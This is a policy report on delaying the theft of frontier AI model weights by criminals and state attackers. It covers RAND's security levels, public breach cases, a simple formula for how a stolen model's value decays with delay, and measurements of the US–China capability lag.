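# Delaying the theft of frontier AI model weights: what security is worth when it cannot be perfect

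## Model weights, the attackers, and what delay means as a goal

The weights of an AI model are numbers set during training. A language model works through long sequences of multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer's computers adjust them gradually over weeks or months until the outputs are good. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, take up terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and the developer may never find out.

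Criminals, competitors and above all foreign intelligence services have reason to steal model weights. Many security specialists doubt that a company can permanently keep them from a determined major state. A more modest aim is to delay the theft, make it more expensive and more likely to be noticed, and shut out attackers with less skill and money. The value of doing this depends on how long stolen weights stay valuable and how much the protection slows research.

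### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

Most later work takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. RAND argues for guarding the weights first because everything expensive about training ends up in them. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of processor that does most AI computing) and cost a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. The weights also reflect the training data, rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4, and the many small improvements in method that a laboratory accumulates. A thief can get the benefit of all this by copying one set of files, while an honest rival has to assemble it again.

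*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls possession of the weights functionally equivalent to having trained the model. That is right for running the model but too strong for building the next one, because the weights do not include the training data, the training code or the experience of the people who trained it.

The remaining requirements are smaller. The thief needs some engineers who know machine learning and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at 2024 prices. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which an expert might partly infer from the weights. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" beside the cost of producing the weights. He was speaking to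 Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

Whether they are small depends on what the thief wants to do. Someone who wants a stolen model's help with a single weapon needs little hardware. A state that wants to use the model across its laboratories and industries needs software and data centres full of chips. Miles Brundage, who earlier led policy research at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a working AI system also includes an interface, tools and ways of making the model spend more computation on a hard question. So delay should be measured up to the point when the thief can use the copy, which may be some time after the theft.

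A developer can monitor what customers ask through its own service and train its model to refuse dangerous requests. Neither safeguard helps once a thief runs the model, because the developer can no longer see the requests and, as Nevo notes, the thief can train the refusals away.

Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. An engineer can memorize an algorithmic idea but not terabytes of numbers. And she seldom needs to read the raw numbers, since most work on a model can go through an interface that returns only its outputs.

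### The attackers and the security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them. Attackers in each class can do everything those in the class below can. Five "security levels", SL1 to SL5, describe the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should hold off | Who they typically are | RAND's claim | Independent layers of defence |
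|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | Hobbyists, and better hackers firing at random | Likely thwarts them | None specified |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists | Lone professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | Likely thwarts most | None specified |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, angry employees | Likely thwarts them | Two |
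| SL4 | OC4, standard operations of leading cyber institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Likely thwarts most | Four |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | The handful of operations to which the strongest states give priority | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most | Eight |

The top class, OC5, is far stronger than the attackers most companies plan for. An OC5 operation may be comparable to 1,000 people with skills "years ahead of the (public) state of the art" in fields including hacking, human intelligence and physical operations. They may work for years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they can use access and infrastructure that their state has built over decades.

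RAND makes a much weaker claim for SL5 than for the levels below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions. "Most" allows for some operations to succeed, and "plausibly be claimed" implies that the claim would be hard to prove.

None of the definitions gives a duration, either, so a system that holds for one year could earn the same level as one that holds for ten. RAND warns that its estimates of how feasible each type of attack is apply to a single operation, and that many attempts together have a higher chance of success. If each attempt had a 5% chance (an invented figure), twenty independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success. RAND judges that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though that total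 covers all their targets.

The scale's upper levels are also less settled than its lower ones. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and on what weaker attackers can do, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everybody, while others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. The question of how long a good defence would delay a major state therefore concerns the part of the scale where experts disagree most.

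RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart (2025), *Security*) that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, a few had some SL4 measures, and some were well behind. She stressed that nobody publishes this information. Her estimate is an informed guess, and practice may have changed since then.

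### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Leading companies had suffered other breaches, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. Thiergart also cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The leaked models were a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, and someone with legitimate access passed one on. No one broke in, but the result for the developer was much the same as if someone had.

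A case in autumn 2026 came closer to theft. Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Later that month intruders got into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and, on 24 October, ran their own workload on them. On 9 November the company reported that the early-October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese summary of the same notice, 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, specifies unfinished model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions only datasets and other "AI-related data".

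All three accounts rest on what Fireworks disclosed, so they do not confirm one another. If the Chinese summary is right, criminals have reached model weights, though unfinished ones that belonged to a hosting company's customers. None of the three mentions a finished frontier model. The attackers seem to have been after access to AI services rather than weights, since Fireworks connects the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal such access and resell it.

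According to 杨, the company's first notice, on 9 October, reported no sign that model data had leaked. The company found signs of a leak only after a month of forensic work, even though it was looking hard and the attacker was a criminal gang.

We can infer much less from the absence of reported thefts when the attacker is a state. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never hears of the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they know about. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds operation, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence. The attackers planted hidden access in 18,000 organisations through a routine software update, picked more than 200 for closer attention, and had about 14 months inside before anyone caught them. Brundage adds that a company might discover a theft without the public ever hearing of it. The lack of reported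 thefts is therefore weak evidence that the defences work, and equally weak evidence that the strongest states already have whatever they want.

### Between giving up and full prevention

Brundage half-jokingly calls people who hold the opposite view "security doomers". They think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth the effort. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other.

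Brundage presents the case for the position fairly before he rejects it. An attacker has many possible ways in and needs only one to work. States will also spend heavily, as with the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars and got through despite Iran's very serious precautions. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. AI companies are harder to secure than a vault, because they have sprawling software, suppliers they barely know and staff who dislike restrictions. And since no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its nearest rival, none can accept security measures that would, say, halve its research speed.

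His reply is to give up on keeping most algorithmic secrets and concentrate on the weights of the few models that matter, aiming to make stealing them cost much more than recreating them. He offers two precedents. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, and the owners of the private keys that secure internet traffic depends on routinely keep them safe, though the keys would be worth billions to a thief.

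The precedents show that extreme security is possible for some objects, but they apply only partly to model weights. A private key is tiny and can be kept in a special-purpose device that it never leaves, while a frontier model's weights have to be spread across a great many chips and in use all day. RAND says a comparable protective device for machine learning still needs research and development.

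Others are working towards full prevention. Thiergart's task force, about 40 people from across the industry, wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a design for facilities at that level, with links that physically carry data in only one direction and mathematical verification of the critical parts. Such facilities would have limited connectivity and software that operators cannot freely change. Even here, the stated target is a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations. Thiergart ended her talk by saying that if the effort fell short, it would still make attacks "a lot more expensive".

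Her fallback points to a goal in its own right. A defence that will eventually fail can still change a theft in four ways.

- It can happen later. The relevant delay is the time from the completion of the model to the day the thief can use the copy. No one can know it in advance, so it takes the form of a range of dates with probabilities attached.
- It can be costlier. The attacker uses up more money, people, tools or time, even if the attack succeeds.
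- It can be noisier. The attempt is more likely to leave traces that the defender sees, ideally while there is still time to stop it.
- Fewer attackers can manage it. SL3 may not stop a top-priority state operation, but it should stop a crime syndicate, and a syndicate with the weights is a serious danger too.

The four effects often occur together, but not always. A decoy file that sets off an alarm makes a theft easier to detect without slowing it. Adding $10 million to the cost of a theft may make it unaffordable for a criminal group but make no difference to a state, especially since, as RAND observes, a state has already paid for most of its tools and can reuse them. Prevention can be treated as a delay that lasts until the weights are no longer useful for anything.

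### An old idea in security

Security engineers have long thought this way. NIST, the US standards agency, has a guide to building systems that keep working under attack, Special Publication 800-160, volume 2. It groups what a defence does to an adversary under five main headings: redirect, preclude, impede, limit and expose. "Delay" is under "impede", as is "exert", which means forcing the adversary to spend more effort or resources for the same result. "Detect" is under "expose". So three of the four effects have a direct counterpart in the guide. Excluding weaker attackers has none, perhaps because it follows from the others, since some attackers drop out if the required time and effort rise far enough.

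Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attack, counting only the time the tools are in use. A TL-15 safe has to hold for 15 minutes against hand tools and power tools, a TL-30 safe for 30 minutes, and a TRTL-30 safe for 30 minutes against cutting torches as well. A rating doesn't mean the safe will stay shut indefinitely. The delay is meant to give police time to respond to an alarm, so a TL-30 safe in a building without an alarm provides much less protection than its label suggests.

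Armies have long applied the same reasoning to ciphers. British forces in the Second Boer War and the First World War used the Playfair cipher, a pencil-and-paper system that a trained analyst could break in hours. That was enough to protect an order to begin a barrage in thirty minutes, but not an ambassador's letters, which had to stay secret far longer. Modern encryption guidance still bases its recommended key lengths on how many years the data must stay secret.

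Delay is useful for a safe because help is on the way, and for a cipher because the message loses its value over time. Model weights are comparable to the cipher only if a stolen model also loses its value. When Rodriguez asked Nevo whether it does, Nevo said it depends on the thief's purpose. In a contest between countries over who has the best models, the arrival of newer ones does matter, though a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. For someone who means to use a model "to do something terrible", it hardly matters that the developer has a better one a few months later.

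## How the value of a stolen model falls with time

In Nevo's contest between countries, a thief gains a period with a better model than its own researchers could have built. The size and length of that advantage depend on when the copy becomes usable, and a short formula can estimate both. The formula is original to this report and deliberately crude.

### A single theft

Suppose the owner and the thief improve their models at the same steady rate, r points a month on some scale of capability, and the thief trails by L months. On the day the owner finishes a new model, the thief's best model is rL points worse. The thief's researchers keep working, so after s months they have made up rs of those points. A copy that becomes usable in month s therefore lifts the thief by only

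r(L − s).

This jump reaches zero at month L, when the thief's researchers have built something just as good by themselves.

The jump is the benefit on the first day. After that the stolen copy stays as it is while the thief's own models catch up with it, so the advantage shrinks by r points a month and disappears at month L. On a graph it forms a right-angled triangle, r(L − s) points high and L − s months long. The total benefit is its area:

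B(s) = ∫ₛᴸ r(L − t) dt = r(L − s)²/2.

The unit is the point-month, one extra point of capability for one month.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into one capability index. The best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so r is about 14/12 points a month. Let L be seven months, purely as an illustration.

| Months until the copy is usable (s) | Jump (points) | Total benefit (point-months) | Share of the benefit of an immediate theft |
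|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 28.6 | 100% |
| 1 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 73% |
| 2 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 51% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The 8.2 points are slightly less than the distance on Epoch's index between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026.

A three-month delay is 43% of the lead but removes 67% of the benefit, because it makes the advantage both smaller and shorter. The first month of delay removes 27% of the benefit and the seventh removes 2%, so a developer who can delay theft for a few months but not for a year still gets most of the value of delay.

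The share of the benefit that remains after a delay is (1 − s/L)², which doesn't depend on r. Before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, Epoch's index rose by only 6 points a year. At that rate, every total in the table would fall by more than half, but the percentages would stay the same. L matters much more than r, because the benefit of an immediate theft grows with the square of L.

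L also has to be measured against the best model the thief could get without stealing. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that stolen weights have much financial value if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind the frontier. If L is two months, an immediate theft yields 2.3 point-months, a twelfth of what it yields when L is seven months.

The formula also shows how much a security standard with a time limit protects. RAND's scale gives each class of attacker a typical length of operation, from several days for amateurs to several years for the top class. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, adds a time limit for the theft itself. A system reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. Dean assumes that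 the leading American company is about six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. On that assumption, a system could meet the standard and still let a thief get 44% of the benefit, if the attack starts when the owner finishes the model and succeeds just after the two months are up.

### A theft of every model

A thief with lasting access has no reason to stop at one model. Suppose the owner finishes a new model every g months and the thief can use each one s months after completion. The thief's best model is s months old when a copy arrives and s + g months old just before the next one arrives, so the lag averages s + g/2 months, provided that s + g is no more than L.

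If a new model comes out every two months, a thief who needs one month to steal each one trails by one to three months, or two on average. A thief who needs five months trails by five to seven, or six on average. Theft therefore shortens the original seven-month lag by an average of five months for the faster thief and one month for the slower one.

These ages slightly overstate how far behind the thief is, because the owner's newest model is itself between zero and two months old. On any given day the thief runs what the owner was running s months earlier, so repeated theft changes the owner's lead from L to s.

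Repeated theft is worth far more than a single theft. With a one-month delay, it yields 70 point-months a year, compared with 21 for a single theft. With a five-month delay, it yields 14 a year. Each extra month of delay gives the owner back one month of lead, so the benefit of repeated theft falls more evenly than that of a single theft. A three-month delay halves the benefit of repeated theft but removes two-thirds of the benefit of a single theft.

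Whether a thief could steal models repeatedly is uncertain. Banerjee thinks attackers might get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, but would not be surprised if they got many. In Dean's scenario, the US government learns of a Chinese theft within a month, and the company moves to a higher security level. A developer that never learns of a theft has no such reason to tighten security, so detecting the first theft is worth more if the thief would otherwise keep stealing.

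### Rivals at different speeds

Few rivals improve at the same rate. If the thief starts G points behind and improves by v points a month, the total benefit of a theft delayed by s months is (G − vs)²/2v. With G still at 8.2 points, a thief improving at half the owner's rate would need 14 months to close the gap by itself. An immediate theft is worth 57 point-months to it, and a three-month delay removes only 38% of that. A thief improving at one and a half times the owner's rate would close the gap in under five months. An immediate theft is worth 19 point-months to it, and the same delay removes 87%. Delay therefore removes a smaller share of the benefit for slow rivals, who also have the most to gain from stealing.

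A follower's speed may also depend on how far behind it is. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower in AI, and splits the follower's progress into its own research and "diffusion", knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it adds less progress as the follower gets closer. In Gan's illustrative example, the follower is six months behind while both are advancing, but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

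A stolen model's capability is fixed, so its value also depends on whether the owner keeps advancing. If the owner does, there is always more to copy, and Gan's follower would reach the stolen model's level in roughly six months without the theft. If the owner pauses, diffusion tapers off and the stolen copy stays useful for about 12 months. Under Gan's simpler constant-speed formulas, a pause makes an immediate theft worth about 50% more, and a three-month delay in the theft then removes 52% of the benefit instead of 75%. Gan's numbers are scenario inputs, not measurements, but it is clear enough that a developer or country that intends to slow down has more to lose from a theft.

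### Progress in jumps

Epoch fits a straight line through 13 record-setting models, but the records scatter widely around it. OpenAI's o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0 points after three months in late 2024, while GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 after two months in 2025. For June 2026, Epoch's 90% range for a new record model was 8 points wide, equal to seven months of average progress. Some of that width is measurement error, but one generation can be worth far more to a thief than another.

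In an extreme case, the whole gap is one breakthrough, which the thief's researchers will also make in month seven. The stolen copy keeps its full 8.2-point advantage until then and has none afterwards. An immediate theft is worth 57 point-months, twice the figure for a gap that closes smoothly. A three-month delay removes 43% of that value, exactly its share of the seven-month lead, because the early months no longer count for more than the late ones.

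The public record favours the smoother picture. *The AI Security Landscape* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the newest models as in line with long-term trends. Its example is an early-2025 forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, which proved largely right. But that is evidence about the best score in the industry, and a particular rival could still get stuck. The closest recent thing to a breakthrough is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, and at least one rival, a strong one, caught up quickly. Four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scores four points higher on Epoch's index.

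### What the thief keeps

The formula also assumes that the thief learns nothing from the stolen model, so the theft leaves it no advantage once its own models catch up. Banerjee thinks this is nearly right for the weights alone, which reveal little beyond the architecture. A possible exception is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because the thief could extract trade secrets by prompting it. One reader of Banerjee's post doubted that this would work.

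A thief who can reach the weights has probably taken other things too, as Banerjee also says. RAND warns in a report on the methods behind AI models that stolen insights could let an adversary make years of progress in less time. The lasting gain is therefore more likely to come from what was stolen alongside the weights than from the weights themselves.

Even a small lasting gain makes theft more valuable and delay less effective. Suppose the thief's own research keeps a quarter of the jump for good. An immediate theft would then leave the thief 2.0 points better off, which adds up to 24.5 point-months every year, nearly as much as the copy itself was worth. A three-month delay cuts this part of the gain by 43% rather than 67%.

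Gan's equation for the follower suggests the opposite. A follower that progresses mostly through diffusion has less left to copy once a theft has brought it closer to the leader. At Gan's rate of 10.6% of the gap per month, a head start for the thief's own research would halve in about six and a half months. This ignores how much a better model helps research. If that help is large, the gain can grow after the theft, and the formula fails. Dean assumes that a lead in this kind of ability can compound.

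### Dangers that stay dangerous

So far this report has treated a stolen model's value only as a matter of closing the thief's gap with the owner. Commercial value does work that way. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure". GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. They estimate that GPT-5 earned about $2 billion in gross profit in those four months, less than the $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before its launch.

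Nevo's other kind of thief, who means to do harm, only needs a model that is good enough, so the stolen copy does not lose value to them until the same ability is available in some other way. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats theft as a danger to society as well as to the developer's business.

A weak group could take years to train an equivalent model itself. RAND found that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a group with only one thirty-second of the original computing power would have to wait for five halvings, or 40 months. Delaying the theft by three months removes less than 8% of that period. The wait could be much shorter if someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability, but then the theft also matters less.

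Delaying theft also gives everyone else time to prepare. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that society's defences depend on how much time passes between a developer telling governments about a dangerous capability and that capability reaching malicious or irresponsible actors. On this view, the period that matters starts at disclosure rather than when the model is finished. A three-month delay is worth a lot if that is long enough to fix the software flaws a model can find, but little if the developer tells nobody or the defence takes three years to build.

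### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have a compact rule for a similar race between the useful life of a secret and the progress of an attacker. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, starts from the expectation that quantum computers will break the public-key encryption now in use. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once such a machine exists. Let x be the number of years the messages must stay secret, y the years it takes to switch to safer encryption, and z the years until the machine arrives. There is a problem if

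x + y > z.

If the switch to new encryption takes y years and messages must stay secret for x years, a message sent with the old encryption on the last day of the switch has to stay secret until year y + x. If messages must stay secret for ten years, the switch takes five, and the machine that can break the old encryption arrives in twelve, some messages become readable three years too early. The rule has become more pressing. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, now plans for a deadline of 2029 instead of 2035, and warns that it is very hard to ensure that nothing sent over a connection needs to stay secret for three years or more.

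For model weights, x is the time until the copy is no longer useful to the thief. The same file can stay useful to a rival state for seven months and to a terrorist group for years, so a defence that is good enough against one can fail badly against the other.

The switching time y works differently for model weights, because a developer can move its existing models behind a new defence, whereas nobody can re-encrypt messages that an adversary has already recorded. Dean expects a top-priority government effort to take about 12 months to get from the third security level to the fifth. The old defences only need to last until that upgrade is complete, not for the 19 months given by Mosca's sum, which adds a shelf life of seven months. The full sum applies only if the thief has already copied the weights in encrypted form and is waiting for a chance to get the key.

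Mosca's inequality also gives a yes-or-no answer, although the loss from a stolen model is a matter of degree. If a model's shelf life is seven months and a thief steals it in month five, the defence fails Mosca's test, but a thief interested only in the race gets 8% of the value of an immediate theft.

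## How large the lead is and how quickly models are replaced

The seven-month lead in the earlier examples is close to what researchers measure. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Other estimates from 2026 run from about six weeks to nine months, depending on the tests, the date and what the estimator counts as catching up.

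### Counting in months

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since that date. The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat until May 2024.

A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until the trailing side releases something better, and then it drops. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Applying Epoch AI's rule to the scores it published in September gives a lag of 7.1 months for that day. On 16 July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. No Chinese company had released a better model by 1 September, so the lag had grown to 5.9 months.

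Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came out the day after the announcement, when the lag was at its smallest. Kimi K3 had just beaten the best American models in a front-end coding test, but by mid-September it had fallen from third to ninth in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people kept describing China as catching up.

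These lags are backward-looking, but the value of a theft depends on how long the thief would need to match the stolen model without stealing it. The two measures would be equal if both sides improved steadily at the same speed, but they don't. Pairing each record-setting American model with the first Chinese model to score at least as high gives the forward-looking gap from the same scores.

| American record | Release | First Chinese model to match it | Months |
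|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
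| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

The median lag is about six and a half months. It may be slightly too low, because three newer records, including GPT-5.4 Pro from March 2026, still had no Chinese match by September. Individual rows are less reliable than the median, since the scores are uncertain by several points. For example, Qwen3 Thinking matched Gemini 2.5 Pro by a margin of 0.1.

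The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, projects a longer wait for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. If their trends continue, the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would match it after nearly nine months, which is towards the top of the range in the table.

For thieves who would otherwise rely on open-weight models, Epoch AI estimates that those models trailed the frontier by four months between January and May 2026. This estimate favors open models, because Epoch reruns its index many times on resampled benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the reruns. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The average gap over the period was 8 points, which the frontier takes about seven months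 to cover at 14 points a year. Epoch also suspects that its estimate is too low, partly because open models do worse on private tests than on public ones.

### The choice of tests

The US government's centre for testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier. The method comes from exam design. Every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

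p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimated model abilities and task difficulties together, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch's index is based on the same theory. On CAISI's scale, the odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out a day later. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

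On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so a developer could not have tuned a model to them. Eight months is therefore the more believable estimate for general ability.

Kimi K3 prompted the same dispute. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. As scaling01 points out, none of the 35 covered cyber skills or long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index.

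The lag also varies by skill. The UK's AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (*Import AI 465*, 2026). The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat longer on cyber tasks with many steps, which are closer to real attacks.

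CAISI later ran a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI's trend lines for cyber ability are rising in both countries, with the Chinese line consistently below the American one. Kimi K3's own cyber score is very uncertain, though, because CAISI had to estimate it from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

### Percentages and months

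In October 2026 the research group Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The figure comes from LiveBench, a general test on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. A 3% gap could still mean a lag of many months, because a gap in test scores has no fixed relation to time.

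Part of the reason is that test scores have a ceiling. CAISI's overall measure put GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months apart, but they scored 99% and 96% on a mathematics contest, a gap of only 3%. On PortBench, a harder, private test of converting software from one programming language to another, they scored 78% and 44%. Some of the fall from 15% to 3% may therefore have happened because the leading models had few questions left to get right.

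A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July and Claude Fable 5, the leader, scored 162.5. That gap is also 3%, and it corresponds to a lag of more than four months. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would become 8% though no model had changed.

At the other extreme, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. By then the best American model had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model had 47. Part of the change since July comes from new American releases and from a revision of the index that put Chinese models slightly further back.

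The article's nine-month figure is a forecast. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, then allows for two newer obstacles, tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and better defences against distillation. The article doesn't explain how these bring the gap to nine months. It also cites an Epoch comparison that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That estimate is better grounded and close to the long-run average.

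### What release dates leave out

All of these measurements count from a model's release, but a thief can take the model as soon as it exists. If American companies wait longer to release finished models than Chinese companies do, the true lead is the lag in release dates plus the difference in those waits.

Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models for months before release, while Chinese developers seem to hurry theirs out. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds two months to the lead to account for this. In July, scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier mainly because the American companies were holding back better models. New releases had pushed it down to ninth by September, which fits that explanation.

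The two-month figure is one author's judgement, and the lead at the time of any given theft could be longer or shorter. If the figure is right, the lead is about nine months, and by the earlier formula an immediate theft is worth about 65% more than it would be with a seven-month lead.

### How often the best model changes

The gain of 14 points a year on Epoch's index comes in uneven steps. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the median wait from one record to the next was 52 days, with a range of 16 to 104 days. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records and took a median of 58 days to beat its own previous record. That is about the two months assumed earlier for a thief who steals every model.

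Some of these records would have been worth little to a thief who already had the previous model. o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro scored less than half a point above o3 and GPT-5, and they are probably the same weights with more computation per question, which a thief with enough chips could also provide. Without those two, OpenAI's median wait is 96 days. The pace also slows at times. Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June 2026 and still held it on 1 September, 12 weeks later.

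A model stops being the best much sooner than it stops being valuable to a rival that is behind. GPT-5 held the record for two months, but no Chinese model matched it for eight months. During the last six of those months, a Chinese thief with a copy of GPT-5 would have had a model that its owner had already surpassed but that was still better than anything China could make. At the median pace, the record is broken about four times during a lag of six and a half months.

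### How the lead leaks without theft

American companies have so much more computing power than their Chinese rivals that their lead ought to be longer than it is. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP estimated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

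IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation. A company that distils a stronger model sends it huge numbers of questions, records the answers and as much of the reasoning as it can see, and trains its own model to imitate them. IFP calibrated this estimate on the little evidence there is, such as experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is consistent with IFP's estimate, since a factor of 16 is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months, and a factor of four is two doublings, or about 6.5 months.

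The estimates add up less neatly if the true lead is nine months instead of six or seven, because the 13 months then leave room for only about four months of help from all sources. Chinese laboratories may also simply be more efficient, in which case distillation is being credited with gains that came from their skill. ChinaTalk doubts this, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

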